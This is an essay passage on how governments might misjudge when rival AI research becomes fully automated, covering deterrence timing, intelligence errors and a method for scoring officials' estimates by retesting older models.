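Suppose AI makes research 10% faster every month, and a rival has decided to act when research reaches twice its original speed, which happens in the eighth month. If the rival's estimates of research speed can be wrong by a quarter in either direction, it may think the speed has doubled as early as the fifth month or as late as the eleventh. Because the growth is smooth, nothing unusual happens in the eighth month to correct the error.

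Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the shift from research in which AI assists people to research in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without them would stand out. They expect this fully automated stage to last months to years before it produces superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney's post adds that if progress accelerates, even a short lag could become a large gap in capability, which would give a rival more reason to act.

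A vague threat may affect what the threatened state believes, but the state making the threat still has to know when to carry it out. Full automation of research would be a real change, yet a company could reach it by handing over one task after another. If the share of research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" kept rising, an outside observer would struggle to tell 90% from 100%. If the automated stage lasted six months, a government that assessed its rivals twice a year would on average miss the first three months.

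Governments can err by acting on weak evidence or by waiting for better evidence. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that needs few chips. Watching more indicators would reduce the risk of missing something, but each additional indicator could also produce false alarms.

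Mistakes in timing need not lead to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that preventive war over AI is unlikely, though more likely when a state is preserving a monopoly than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, when the leader notices that its lead is ending may matter more than when the follower notices that it is behind. Mueller stresses in Kreps and colleagues that decision-makers' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual pace.

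### How to tell whether a government is lagging

Since policy is a poor guide to what a government believes, researchers would need dated estimates to compare with later evidence. A useful estimate would state:

- which countries and which kind of capability it covered;
- how far one was behind the other, with a range;
- what the officials expected in a year's time;
- which evidence they had, and how old it was.

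Researchers can retest old AI models such as R1, which historians cannot do with the Russian army of 1904. To check Raimondo's estimate, they could give Chinese models from December 2023 and older American models the same new tasks. If the best Chinese model matched an American model from the start of 2023, China was about a year behind and she overestimated the gap. The testers would have to give both models the same tools, because new software can make an old model perform much better than it did on release. Until companies opened their records, the comparison would exclude models they never released.

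Researchers would need more than one wrong estimate to show that a government was slow to notice a shift. Suppose a government reports every quarter that its rival is six months behind. If later tests put the true gaps at five, seven, six and eight months, the errors go both ways, so the reports were noisy but not clearly late. If the true gaps were six, five, four and three months, the government was repeating an old estimate while its rival caught up. Researchers should also count false alarms and check whether officials treated good and bad news alike.

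The same method works for economic and military estimates, but the later evidence would take years to arrive. Many official estimates will also stay secret for decades, and until they are released outsiders can score only officials' public statements. The Politburo's records from the 1980s show that officials' private views can be much gloomier.
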